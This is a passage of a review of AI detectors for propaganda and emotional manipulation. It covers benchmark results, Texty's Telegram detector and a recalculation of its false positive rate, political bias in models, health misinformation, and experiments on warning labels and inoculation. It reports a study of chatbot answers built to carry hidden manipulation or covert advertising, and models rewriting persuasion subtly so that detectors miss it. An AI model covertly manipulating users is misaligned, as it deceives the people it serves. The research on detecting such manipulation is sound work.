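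Across all the English texts and all four detectors, subtle rewriting lowered F1 by an average of 20%, while free writing from a summary raised it by 10%. The pattern was the same in the other five languages. AI-written persuasion is therefore not harder to detect in general. Text generated with instructions only to persuade tends to be obviously persuasive. When told to be subtle, the models replace forceful wording with plain statements and hedges such as "might", and the detectors miss more of the persuasion.

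Half of the texts in every test were persuasive, so a detector that always answered yes would score 0.67. Gemini scored slightly lower, 0.65, on subtle rewrites. No detector scored above 0.67 on the human-written Reddit posts, and the highest score on the AI versions was 0.71. Persuasion in the Reddit posts is mostly ordinary argument, which may contain few of the signs the models rely on.

Modzelewski and colleagues checked that the subtle texts were still persuasive. Two annotators reviewed 400 generated English texts of all kinds, and both agreed that about 98% were persuasive and followed the instructions. A weakness of the design is that the AI produced only persuasive texts, while people wrote all the unpersuasive ones. A detector that reacted to the style of AI writing would have had an unfair advantage, which might explain some of the high scores on free writing but not the low scores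 on subtle texts. The benchmark also tests only for persuasion in general, so it doesn't show how well the models would recognise a subtle appeal to fear.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these tests are old by the standards of December 2026. Jose and Greenstadt tested models from early 2024, and the newest models in Creanga and colleagues' October 2026 paper were GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash 2.5. There don't seem to be any published tests of the models now on sale, so their accuracy at detecting propaganda techniques is unknown.

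Past gains are only a rough guide to how newer models will score. In the article-level test, OpenAI's models improved from 0.43 for GPT-3.5 to 0.61 for GPT-4.1, and Google's from 0.37 for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.64 for Gemini Flash 2.5. Kmainasi and colleagues found less consistent gains. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about twice as high as Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from 2024, at finding and naming phrases when neither had extra training. But the smaller model scored slightly higher, 0.68 against 0.66, at deciding whether a sentence contained any propaganda.

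A stronger model won't necessarily score much higher, because the annotators whose labels it has to match often disagree with each other.

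## Errors on political and health posts

Benchmark scores come from texts that people have already labelled. When a newsroom or a health agency runs a detector on live posts, it has no labels to check the results against, and manipulative posts may be much rarer than in the test.

### Texty's Telegram detector

Texty, a Ukrainian data-journalism newsroom, trained a detector to measure how manipulative the country's most popular Telegram channels are. Fourteen annotators, mainly experienced journalists and media analysts, labelled 9,512 posts, and five members of the newsroom reviewed their work. Texty then fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 7,604 of these posts and tested it on the other 1,908. Its article on the project, *Carousel of Emotions*, lists ten techniques:

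- loaded language
- glittering generalities
- euphoria, which uses good news to lift morale
- appeal to fear
- fear, uncertainty and doubt, which makes people distrust someone or something
- bandwagon
- thought-terminating clichés, stock phrases that discourage further thought
- whataboutism
- cherry picking, which leaves out facts that don't fit
- straw man

Texty ran the detector on posts from the summer of 2024, taken from the 50 most popular news channels and the 50 most popular political ones. The results varied enormously:

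| Channel | What it is | Posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rezident | A Russian channel that claims to be Ukrainian | 90% |
| Trukha | One of Ukraine's most popular news channels | About 45% |
| Politika Strany | The channel of a pro-Russian outlet that is blocked in Ukraine | 20% |
| Suspilne | Ukraine's public broadcaster | Under 2% |

Texty cautions that emotional wording isn't always bad. It sees nothing wrong with celebrating Olympic medals, and it doesn't expect a Ukrainian brigade to describe its battles without emotion. A low score doesn't make a channel trustworthy, either. Texty attributes Politika Strany's fairly low score to propagandists imitating a balanced news outlet.

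The labels also reflect wartime judgements. Texty held a focus group where Ukrainian journalists, editors and analysts discussed, among other things, which techniques were justified during active fighting. Texty divided fear, uncertainty and doubt into subtypes that include doubts about the Ukrainian government and about the armed forces. An accurate report of army corruption also raises doubts about the army, so the annotators had to decide when such a report became manipulation. A detector trained on their labels will tend to repeat those decisions, even where readers would disagree.

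### What a precision of 91% means

The detector classified 86% of the test posts correctly and had a precision of 91%, meaning that 9% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Texty wrongly takes the precision to mean that the detector misclassified only 9% of harmless posts. Texty doesn't give the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that the detector flagged.

To work it out, we need the share of posts that were manipulative. *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) describes a competition that used posts Texty had labelled for the same ten techniques. The competition had 9,557 posts, 45 more than Texty's article mentions, so the two collections are almost certainly the same apart from a few additions. Annotators found manipulation in 6,496 of them, or 68%.

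If Texty's test posts had the same mix, 680 out of every 1,000 were manipulative and 320 were harmless. Let *t* be the number of manipulative posts that the detector flags and *f* the number of harmless ones. The published precision and accuracy then give two equations:

t / (t + f) = 0.91

t + (320 − f) = 860

The solution is about 599 for *t* and 59 for *f*:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
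| Manipulative | 599 | 81 |
| Harmless | 59 | 261 |

The false positive rate is 59 out of 320, or about 18%, twice the figure in Texty's article. Recall is 599 out of 680, or 88%.

The high precision owes a lot to the number of manipulative posts in the test. A program that flagged every post would already have a precision of 68%. For any base rate *b*, precision is:

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

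The next table keeps recall at 88% and the false positive rate at 18%, and varies the share of manipulative posts among 1,000:

| Manipulative posts | Right flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 599 | 59 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 440 | 92 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 176 | 148 | 0.54 |
| 5% | 44 | 175 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 9 | 183 | 0.05 |

When 5% of posts are manipulative, only about one in five of the detector's flags is correct. Its error rates are the same as before, but 950 of every 1,000 posts are now harmless, up from 320, so it produces more false positives. Its false positive rate would have to fall below 5% for half of its flags to be correct.

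These figures are based on the assumption that error rates are the same across channels, but Texty's own results suggest that they aren't. If the detector flagged 18% of harmless posts everywhere, it would have flagged about 18% of Suspilne's posts even if none were manipulative, but it flagged under 2%. It evidently makes few mistakes on dry news reports, so the false positives in the test probably came from livelier posts. On a channel that writes with feeling but argues fairly, the false positive rate could be well above 18%. Politika Strany's 20% is also hard to interpret, because a harmless channel would get about 18% at the test's error rate.

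### New channels and other languages

As in the tests on news, naming the techniques was harder than spotting manipulation in general. The best of the 22 teams had a macro-F1 of 0.49. The second-placed system, described in *Hidden Persuasion* (Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych, 2025), had an F1 of 0.78 for loaded language and 0.45 for appeal to fear, but only 0.30 for whataboutism and 0.22 for bandwagon.

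Even these scores may overstate how well the systems would perform on new posts. Kyslyi and colleagues acknowledge that the training and test posts could come from the same channels and weeks, and recommend testing on later posts from other channels. Such overlap may have helped a simple baseline by Akhynko and colleagues, which scored 0.41 against 0.45 for the full system. The baseline used no fine-tuned language model, only features such as a post's length, its links and its similarity to labelled training posts. Comparing a post with earlier ones works well if channels repeat themselves, but would presumably work less well on channels absent from the training data.

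A detector could also learn to treat Russian itself as a sign of manipulation, because annotators marked 76% of the Russian-language posts as manipulative, compared with 62% of the Ukrainian-language ones. This could cause errors on posts by the many Ukrainians who write in Russian. The competing teams could not easily check for this, because the test posts had no language labels.

### Rare cases and stronger models

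In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether better models solve the problem of false alarms. They used a different kind of text, chatbot answers containing what they call hidden intentions, such as emotional manipulation or covert advertising. They had two small models produce answers to 4,000 prompts, half with one of ten hidden intentions and half without. Other models then judged the answers, given either a description of the particular intention to look for or only a general instruction to look for manipulation.

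The first three columns of figures are averages from the study. The last column applies the formula above to a case where only 5% of answers are manipulative.

| Judge | False positive rate | Recall | F1 in the test | Precision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, particular description | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1, general instruction | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4, general instruction | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
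| o3, general instruction | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4, general instruction | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 have the same F1, but when manipulation is rare, about 28% of GPT-5.4's flags would be correct, compared with 7% of Claude Opus 4's. OpenAI's o3, the judge with the lowest F1, would have the highest precision, though it misses more than half of the manipulative answers. F1 on a test with equal numbers of manipulative and non-manipulative answers is therefore a poor guide to which model to use on a stream of mostly harmless posts.

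Srivastav and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't close the gap, since GPT-5.4 has a slightly lower F1 than GPT-4.1. This is too pessimistic for settings where manipulation is rare. At a base rate of 5%, GPT-5.4's F1 would be about 0.40 and GPT-4.1's about 0.30, because GPT-5.4 raises roughly half as many false alarms, but about seven in ten of its flags would still be wrong. The manipulation in the test was deliberately obvious, and subtler cases would probably lower recall.

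### Does the politician's name matter?

A fair detector should treat two posts alike if they call different politicians "a disgrace to the nation". The best evidence on whether detectors do this comes from related tasks.

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences about politicians from European news, such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict." Seven models judged, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person. Only the name and matching pronouns changed, so the verdict on each sentence should have stayed the same.

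To measure how much the verdicts varied with the name, they calculated the entropy of the verdicts on each sentence, as ExTax does for its models' votes. An entropy of 0 would mean that every name got the same verdict, and the average was above 0 for all 42 combinations of model and language. The models tended to judge a sentence more favourably when it named a left-wing, centre-left or centrist politician than when it named one on the right or far right. Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones.

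As a check, the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones that matched each politician's gender, birth year and country. Most of the political pattern disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. Women's names still got slightly better verdicts, and Russian and non-Western names got worse ones. This is good evidence that what the models had learned about real politicians affected their verdicts.

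This makes a similar bias in propaganda detection plausible, because deciding whether a phrase is name calling or casts doubt on someone also depends on how negative it seems. But a sentiment test can't show the size or direction of that bias. A model might be more likely to flag an insult to a far-right politician because it rates the insult as especially harsh, or less likely to because it classifies the insult as a fair description.

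Other studies have changed the source of a text instead of the person it describes. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, then repeated the vote with each motion attributed to different parties. Most models became less supportive when a motion was attributed to a right-wing conservative or far-right party, and GPT-4o mini did so in all three countries. Llama 2 was among the exceptions, often becoming more supportive whichever party was named.

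The stated nationality of an author can also change how a model judges a text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. When the statements were attributed to "a person from China", the agreement score of DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, was about 6 points lower on average, and 24 points lower on international relations, than when no source was named. It gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was Chinese; its stated reason was that a Chinese person should support China's official position. On the war in Gaza, however, the model agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors.

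These two studies measure support and agreement. Someone can oppose a motion and still see that it contains no loaded language, so a detector might be less biased than these studies suggest. The results are still a reason not to give a detector the account name or party unless it needs them.

Instructions can also introduce bias. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models left-wing or right-wing personas and had them look for hate speech against political groups. With a left-wing persona, a small Llama model flagged more content as hate speech, regardless of which group the content attacked. Larger models showed a more complicated pattern, which the study calls "ideological defensiveness". *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) found that partisan personas also polarised models' endorsement of political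 messages, particularly those that used persuasion techniques. Without a persona, the models generally didn't endorse such messages.

Researchers sometimes check for bias by repeating an analysis with other models. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to label eight rhetorical strategies in American news programmes. The conclusions held when the analysis was repeated with four other models, using the same prompts and 10,000 episodes. The findings are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-4o, but the check can't rule out a bias that all five models share. In the test with politicians' names, seven models from several companies and countries leaned in the same direction.

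Swapping the names in sentences that annotators have already marked for propaganda would be a more direct test, but no one seems to have published one. If such a test found a bias, replacing names with invented ones before running the detector might reduce it. This would also make some techniques harder to detect, such as a charge of hypocrisy, which is easier to recognise when the text shows who is making it.

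### Activists and reclaimed slurs

Activists often use slogans, strong language and urgent calls to act, all of which appear on the technique lists. A detector that labels a slogan in an activist's post as a "slogan" is correct, but it is an error to then count the post as manipulative because it contains a listed technique.

Most of the evidence on minority speech comes from hate speech detection. Some groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them and use them among themselves to show solidarity. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites research in which classifiers mislabelled reclaimed LGBTQIA+ language as hateful. It also cites work by Shahid and Vashistha on Bangladeshi Facebook users, who lost whole groups to moderation as well as posts, including humour and political resistance. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) attributes errors of this kind to classifiers relying on the presence of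 a word instead of how the writer uses it. Such classifiers also associate features of African American English with toxicity. The paper notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to the moderation of legitimate speech.

A propaganda detector could easily make the same mistake, since a slur is normally a clear case of name calling. The simpler classifiers that Srivastav and colleagues tried had a similar weakness. They often flagged harmless answers that only shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones. No one knows how often propaganda detectors wrongly flag minority speech.

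### Detecting health misinformation

In *Using Persuasive Writing Strategies to Explain and Detect Health Misinformation*, Kamali, Romain and colleagues (2022) tested whether persuasive strategies help identify false health claims. They collected 242 articles whose main claims fact-checkers had rated, and labelled each sentence using a scheme with 12 broad groups of strategies, such as emotional appeals, personal anecdotes as evidence and politicising health issues. On a sample of 25 articles, the three annotators' average agreement (kappa) was 0.88, much higher than in the propaganda collections, though they had developed the scheme together.

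A fine-tuned RoBERTa model had a macro-F1 of 0.69 at deciding whether a sentence was persuasive and 0.38 at naming the broad group. The researchers then gave RoBERTa and GPT-4 different information about each claim and had them judge whether it was true. The table shows the macro-F1 for these judgments, using the best version of RoBERTa. "Detected strategies" come from the fine-tuned detector.

| Information given | RoBERTa | GPT-4 |
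|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Claim and detected strategies | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Claim and human-labelled strategies | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Claim and article | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claim, article and detected strategies | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Claim, article and human-labelled strategies | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The human labels improved the results, but the detector's labels worsened them or made no difference. Kamali and colleagues conclude that accurate strategy labels improve misinformation detection and that noisy ones can harm it.

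Some of the human labels record the result of a check, such as "narrative with details verified to be false" or a source "verified to be credible", so a model that receives them already has part of the answer. The labels may therefore help partly for reasons other than persuasion. The test also had only 49 articles, so GPT-4's improvement from 0.90 to 0.93 is a difference of one or two articles. GPT-4 reached 0.92 when it identified the strategies itself from examples, but that gain is about one article.

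One error involved a true report that Finnish researchers would begin human trials of a vaccine for type 1 diabetes. The human annotators had marked only ways of establishing legitimacy, such as citing a credible source. The detector added exaggeration, anxiety, misuse of scientific evidence and several other strategies. Given these labels, the model classified the claim as misinformation. Kamali and colleagues attribute the error to the extra labels, but the model had made the same mistake when given the claim alone, so the labels did not create it.

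A model can reach a correct verdict through reasoning that would fail on other articles. When GPT-4 rejected a false claim that a government was banning organic farming, it cited the article's use of fear, exaggeration and distrust of government and corporations. The same reasoning would count against an accurate article about a company hiding a dangerous product.

### Supportive and neutral health posts

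Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments*, examined whether models recognise both sides of a health debate equally well. They tested how accurately three models from 2024 identified the stance of social media posts about heated tobacco and the HPV vaccine, which protects against several cancers.

On Facebook, all three models recognised posts against the HPV vaccine better than posts in favour of it. The gap was largest for Gemini 1.0 Pro, which recognised 92% of posts against the vaccine and 68% of posts in favour. If a health agency used that model to monitor a debate with equal numbers of posts on each side, and the model made no other errors, opponents would appear to have written 57% of the posts that took a side. On Twitter, however, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 recognised posts in favour of the vaccine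 better.

The models made more errors on neutral posts. Llama 3, the most accurate model on posts that took a side, correctly identified only 31% of neutral Facebook posts about the vaccine. When the models misclassified a post that took a side, they mostly labelled it neutral. These tests measure stance, so they don't show that the models would label a neutral or pro-vaccine post manipulative.

### True warnings

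Official warnings are harder for a fear detector to classify because they often try to frighten people for good reason, and fear appeals that tell people how to protect themselves change behaviour. *Linguistic Patterns in Pandemic-Related Content* (2025) describes emotional appeals as useful for health campaigns but also as a trigger that helps misinformation spread.

If the model finds fear in a post, ExTax's prompt requires it to begin its explanation with the words "This post contains language that may be intended to make you feel fear". Those words would accurately describe the engineer's sound warning about unsafe tap water in Ashby, but under the prompt, that warning would still count as emotional manipulation.

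No published test seems to measure how often detectors flag genuine warnings from health agencies. Texty's project can't be used to estimate this, because it left out channels that post only about air raids, blackouts or approaching missiles and drones. That was sensible for a study of news and political channels, but it removed the posts most likely to be both frightening and true. A useful test would include official alerts, sincere warnings that turned out to be wrong, and hoaxes written in the same style, and would report the false positive rate for each. It would also count the labels "appeal to fear" and "manipulative" separately. These errors matter to health agencies because a warning label on a true post may affect whether readers believe it.

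### After Covid-19

Many collections of health misinformation date from the Covid-19 pandemic, so a detector trained on them may have learned its vocabulary along with more general signs of manipulation. The names of particular vaccines and politicians would help the detector on other Covid-19 posts, but not on a rumour about measles. ExTax scored lower on articles than on Covid-19 posts, but the two sets differ in type of text as well as topic, so the change of topic may not explain the lower score.

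The chatbot study by Srivastav and colleagues separated the two better. They trained simple classifiers to recognise a hidden intention in one context, then tested them on the same intention in another. For several of the ten intentions, F1 dropped below 0.15. These classifiers are weaker than a modern fine-tuned language model, but the result shows how much a detector can depend on the context of its training examples.

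Prompted models don't need training examples on each topic, which should make them less vulnerable to changes of topic. But in tests by Kim and colleagues, they were generally less accurate on heated tobacco than on the HPV vaccine. The researchers suggest that the models had seen less text about heated tobacco, which is newer and less widely discussed. A new disease would pose the same problem in its first weeks, when little has been written about it and health agencies most need to know which rumours are spreading.

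## Experiments on readers: emotional wording and warning labels

A warning about emotional wording is useful only if the wording misleads readers and the warning changes what they believe or do. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in online experiments that randomly assign which version of a post, or which label, each person sees.

### Adding emotion to bad arguments

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested whether emotional wording makes faulty logic harder to spot. They took 200 short fallacious arguments from a collection drawn from educational websites, with 40 for each of five types, such as circular claims and personal attacks. Language models then wrote four emotional versions of each argument by adding a personal story or a vivid image, or by replacing neutral words with loaded ones. The researchers picked the model,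 method and target emotion at random. In one example of loaded wording, a model replaced "don't like" with "hate" in "People who don't like K-pop are racist".

Three people rated each of the 1,000 arguments. They chose the type of fallacy or answered "none", named the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing the argument was.

| | Original arguments | Emotional versions |
|---|---|---|
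| Judged fallacious | 91% | 86% |
| Macro-F1 for naming the fallacy | 0.56 | 0.48 |

In relative terms, readers' accuracy at noticing a fallacy fell by 5.5% and their F1 score for naming it fell by 14.5%. Loaded words lowered performance the most with three of the four models, even though they added the least text. But readers rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, and 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible, "not convincing at all".

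Every argument in the test was fallacious, so the results don't show whether emotion made readers worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or just more lenient towards all of them. The rewriting may also have changed some of the fallacies. In a preliminary check of eight models, the original faulty reasoning survived in 89% of the emotional versions. Chen and colleagues then kept the models and methods that preserved it best, but any fallacy that changed would still count as a reader's mistake. The claim in the K-pop example changed slightly, since hating a kind of music is more extreme than not liking it.

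The results for particular emotions are weaker. Readers rarely agreed on what an argument made them feel (kappa between about 0 and 0.14, depending on the group of raters), and they reported no emotion in nearly half of the ratings. Readers who reported fear had an F1 of 0.28 at naming fallacies, compared with 0.44 for those who felt nothing and 0.50 for those who felt angry. Fear may have impaired their reasoning, but readers were not randomly assigned to feel afraid, and some may have felt afraid because they had already accepted the argument. Fear was also the emotion reported least often, so its score comes from relatively few ratings.

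### The same claim in plain and emotional words

*Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (Phillips, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people believed false claims, rather than whether they overlooked fallacies. The researchers wrote a plain and an emotional version of each claim and randomly varied which one people saw, in two experiments with about 1,000 people each. When there was no fact-check, people unexpectedly believed the emotional versions less, by 4.1% in one experiment and 9.8% in the other.

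They also reanalysed data in which 509 people rated 32 headlines, half of them true. Emotional wording reduced belief in both true and false headlines, but by two and a half times as much for the false ones. The wording therefore made people slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones, at least when the two were equally common.

Readers seem to treat emotional wording as a sign that a claim is unreliable. In one of the experiments, only some of the pairs of claims had aroused clearly different levels of negative feeling in a pretest. Emotional wording reduced belief by about two thirds less in those pairs than in the others, although the paper's discussion states the opposite. Emotional wording may make readers doubt a claim, while the feeling it arouses may lead some of them to believe it after all. In both experiments, people in a more negative mood believed the false claims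 more, whichever wording they saw. Bago and colleagues similarly found in earlier work that people who felt some emotion about a headline were more likely to believe it.

Phillips and colleagues found that posts with more negative language were reposted more, in an analysis of about 34,000 posts on X that other users had annotated with corrections. After adjusting for features such as the number of followers, posts with very negative language had an expected 3,047 reposts, compared with 2,281 for posts with very little negative language. These figures are correlations, but they suggest that emotional wording can help a claim spread even if it makes the claim less believable.

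Xue, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the influence of message features on health misinformation sharing intention*, analysed 1,393 responses from an experiment and found that people were more willing to share false health posts with a negative emotional appeal than with a positive one, partly because the negative posts seemed more credible. Very strong negative appeals also prompted people to check the claim, which reduced sharing somewhat. The experiment had no neutral version, so it doesn't contradict the finding that plain wording is more believable than emotional wording.

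### Labels on posts

In *What's in a Label?*, Jose, Geeng and colleagues (2025) tested labels for propaganda techniques in a randomised trial with 1,187 people. The researchers themselves labelled social media posts that used such techniques, including fallacies and appeals to emotion. Participants were 2.4 times less likely to say they would share a post when it had a label. Sharing intentions also depended on participants' political affiliation.

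The trial shows what correct labels can do, but a detector would also label some harmless posts, and people might avoid sharing those too. Jamieson, Hara and Akiyama (2025), in *Flagging Emotional Manipulation*, used a design better suited to this problem, surveying 945 Americans about true and false health posts with various labels warning of manipulative content. They studied such labels because software can't yet detect misinformation fully automatically but can recognise the emotionally manipulative language that often goes with it. Participants reacted differently to different types of label, so a result for one type may not hold for another.

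People may also give a machine's warning more weight than it deserves. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 people false information with a warning from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or AI. All four warnings reduced trust in the information, and those from AI worked slightly better than the rest. The warnings were about falsehood, which is a more serious accusation than emotional wording. But if readers trust a detector's labels as much, they will also trust the labels it applies by mistake.

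These experiments measured what people said they would do. Survey participants can easily guess what the researchers hope to find, and they have no friends or followers to impress by sharing a post. People on a real platform may also scroll past a label without reading it. Labels don't always affect every intention equally, either. *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024) found that a general warning reduced people's intentions to comment on posts, but it found only weak evidence of a reduction in intentions to share and none for intentions to like. When the label cited how a post had spread as the reason for the warning, people were still more willing to share posts that matched their politics.

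The best evidence from real platforms comes from labels on sources. In June 2020, Facebook began labelling posts from pages that certain governments control. According to Engadget's *Facebook’s ‘state-controlled media’ labels appear to reduce engagement*, shares of the labelled posts fell by 34% and likes by 46%. These figures compare engagement before and after the change, so other events could have contributed. The study that produced them, *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, also includes two randomised experiments. In these, the labels reduced engagement with Russian and Chinese pages only when people noticed them. People responded favourably when the label named Canada, so they were apparently reacting to the country as much as to the warning.

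Twitter's similar labels did less well in a randomised American experiment. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* reports that the labels had no effect on belief in false claims, seemingly because few people noticed them, whereas fact-checks reduced it. Readers could just as easily miss a small tag that reads "appeal to fear".

### Explanations from a working detector

In most label experiments, the researchers decide which posts get a warning. The tool described in *Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical* (Zavolokina et al., 2024) instead uses a language model to detect propaganda in news articles and explain why a passage may be propaganda. Zavolokina and colleagues found that readers thought more critically and were more aware of propaganda while using it.

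*Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* describes a follow-up study of whether the benefit lasts. The researchers randomly divided 506 people into five groups. Three groups read a first article with a browser extension that used GPT-4o to highlight propaganda techniques. One group also saw explanations, another saw background facts with sources, and the third saw both. All three then read a second article without the tool. The fourth group studied a list of fourteen techniques before reading the second article, and the fifth read it without any help.

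The groups with the tool scored higher on a critical-thinking questionnaire for the first article than the group without help did for the second. When everyone had read the second article unaided, the groups scored about the same. They did so again a week later on a third article, with one small exception among the comparisons.

The researchers conclude that the tool improves critical thinking during use but has no lasting effect. The evidence is stronger for the lack of a lasting effect, because all the groups read the same article in that test. But nobody read the first article without the tool, so the higher scores with the tool and the drop afterwards could both have occurred because that article prompted more criticism than the later one.

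People who had used the tool also felt more aware of propaganda, but they were not significantly better at identifying propagandistic statements. Readers who feel more alert but are no more accurate could be worse off, especially if the detector has missed something. The researchers also mention the risk that people may rely too heavily on such tools and practise less themselves.

### Teaching people in advance

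Another approach is to teach people to recognise emotional manipulation before they encounter it. Psychologists call this inoculation because, as with a vaccine, people see a weakened example of a technique first. The lesson isn't attached to any particular post, so it doesn't require a detector.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about manipulation techniques, including one on emotional language, for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos helped viewers recognise the techniques and make better decisions about what to share. They also ran videos as advertisements on YouTube and later asked users to identify a technique in a headline. Users who had seen a video answered correctly about 5 to 10% more often.

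van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, found a bigger effect on Instagram. They made a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, with the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", and ran it as an advertisement for British users aged 18 to 34. Between one and ten days later, a poll asked users about another made-up headline. Of the people who had seen the video, 60% correctly identified emotional manipulation, compared with 38% of the control group. A second poll five months later found a similar gap of 22 percentage points.

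This is impressive for such a short video, but the evidence has several weaknesses:

- Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow full randomisation.
- The researchers polled only people who had watched at least half of the video, who may have been more interested in the subject.
- Only about 1% of the people who could have answered the poll did so, 806 in all.
- The poll had one question with two possible answers, and the headline really was manipulative.

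The poll did not include a harmless headline, so its results could not show whether the video taught people to recognise manipulation or made them suspicious of every headline.

Recognising manipulation also doesn't necessarily help people recognise falsehoods. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people, using true and false headlines with and without emotional manipulation. A video on emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but did not make them better at telling true headlines from false ones. Combining the video with a prompt to think about accuracy did make them better at this, by increasing their belief in true headlines.

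Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use the lesson without being asked, in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed where they could like and share posts. Partway through, they watched either the video on emotional language or an unrelated one, assigned at random.

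| Posts in the feed | Effect of the video on sharing emotional posts |
|---|---|
| Real tweets (two experiments) | No effect found |
| Invented posts with five kinds of manipulation | No effect found |
| Invented posts made to test emotional manipulation only | Small reduction (*d* = 0.16) |

The video worked only when the simulated feed closely resembled a quiz on the video's contents. Real feeds are even more distracting, so an effect that disappears in a simulated feed is unlikely to return on a real platform. However, the real tweets were emotional but not necessarily manipulative, so people who kept sharing them may have correctly judged that the lesson didn't apply.

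Other teaching has worked better. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation on a simulated platform. Teaching them beforehand reduced their engagement with it more than tagging posts as false did. Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, also found benefits, though willingness to share is again only what people say they would do.

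A direct test on Twitter was inconclusive. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tried to show half of 967,640 accounts a video advertisement about emotional manipulation and the other half an unrelated one. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. But because of Twitter's privacy rules and the advertisements' limited reach, only about 7.5% of the accounts were likely to have seen a video, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones, so the study could have missed even a fairly strong effect. The researchers also found that comparing different periods, from an hour to several days around the start of the campaign, could produce significant results in opposite directions. Field studies that report a single period not chosen in advance therefore deserve some suspicion.

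### The cost to true posts

Warnings can do harm as well as good if they make people distrust or withhold accurate information. Suppose a platform has 1,000 frightening posts, 900 of them true and 100 false, and readers would share 24% of each kind. If a label makes sharing 2.4 times less likely regardless of truth, it has this effect:

| | Shared without labels | Shared with labels | Shares prevented |
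|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | 216 | 90 | 126 |
| False posts | 24 | 10 | 14 |

The label prevents nine true shares for each false one, and a tenth of the posts still shared are false. The example may be too pessimistic in assuming that people treat labelled true and false posts alike. But even a label that worked twice as well on false posts would prevent more true shares than false ones here. This harm occurs even when a detector labels emotional wording correctly, and the detector's mistakes add to it.

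The experiments on wording raise the same problem. Emotional language reduced belief in false headlines two and a half times as much as in true ones, so if a feed contained more than two and a half true headlines for every false one, the total loss of belief would be greater for true headlines. Phillips and colleagues note that most people probably see more true content than false, so emotional wording may do harm mainly by making readers doubt what is true. A label that draws attention to the wording could add to those doubts.

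Replying to critics of inoculation, van der Linden and colleagues accept that a post can be emotional without being fallacious, but argue that the same content can be presented without exploiting people's emotions. They add that official sources can manipulate too, citing statements by Donald Trump and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. about an unproven link between Tylenol and autism. In their view, the lesson lets readers judge content for themselves and only makes them more aware of attempts to influence their feelings. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, which found that inoculation helps people recognise manipulation without making them unduly sceptical of credible content.

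This is a good defence of teaching but a less convincing one of labels. Someone who has watched a video can still decide that a frightening post about unsafe tap water is justified. A label singles out that post, and many readers will take the label as a judgement on the post's warning about the water. Calmer wording might make the warning more believable, but emotional posts tend to spread further, and fear appeals can persuade people to protect themselves.

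A label could instead name the device and ask readers to check whether the claim is accurate. The combined lesson that Pennycook and colleagues tested gives some reason for optimism, since it increased belief in true headlines. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, a label about accuracy made people less willing to share health misinformation and encouraged them to verify it. But all the posts were false, so the experiment can't show whether such a label would also make people less willing to share true warnings.

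## Can detectors help to write more effective manipulation?

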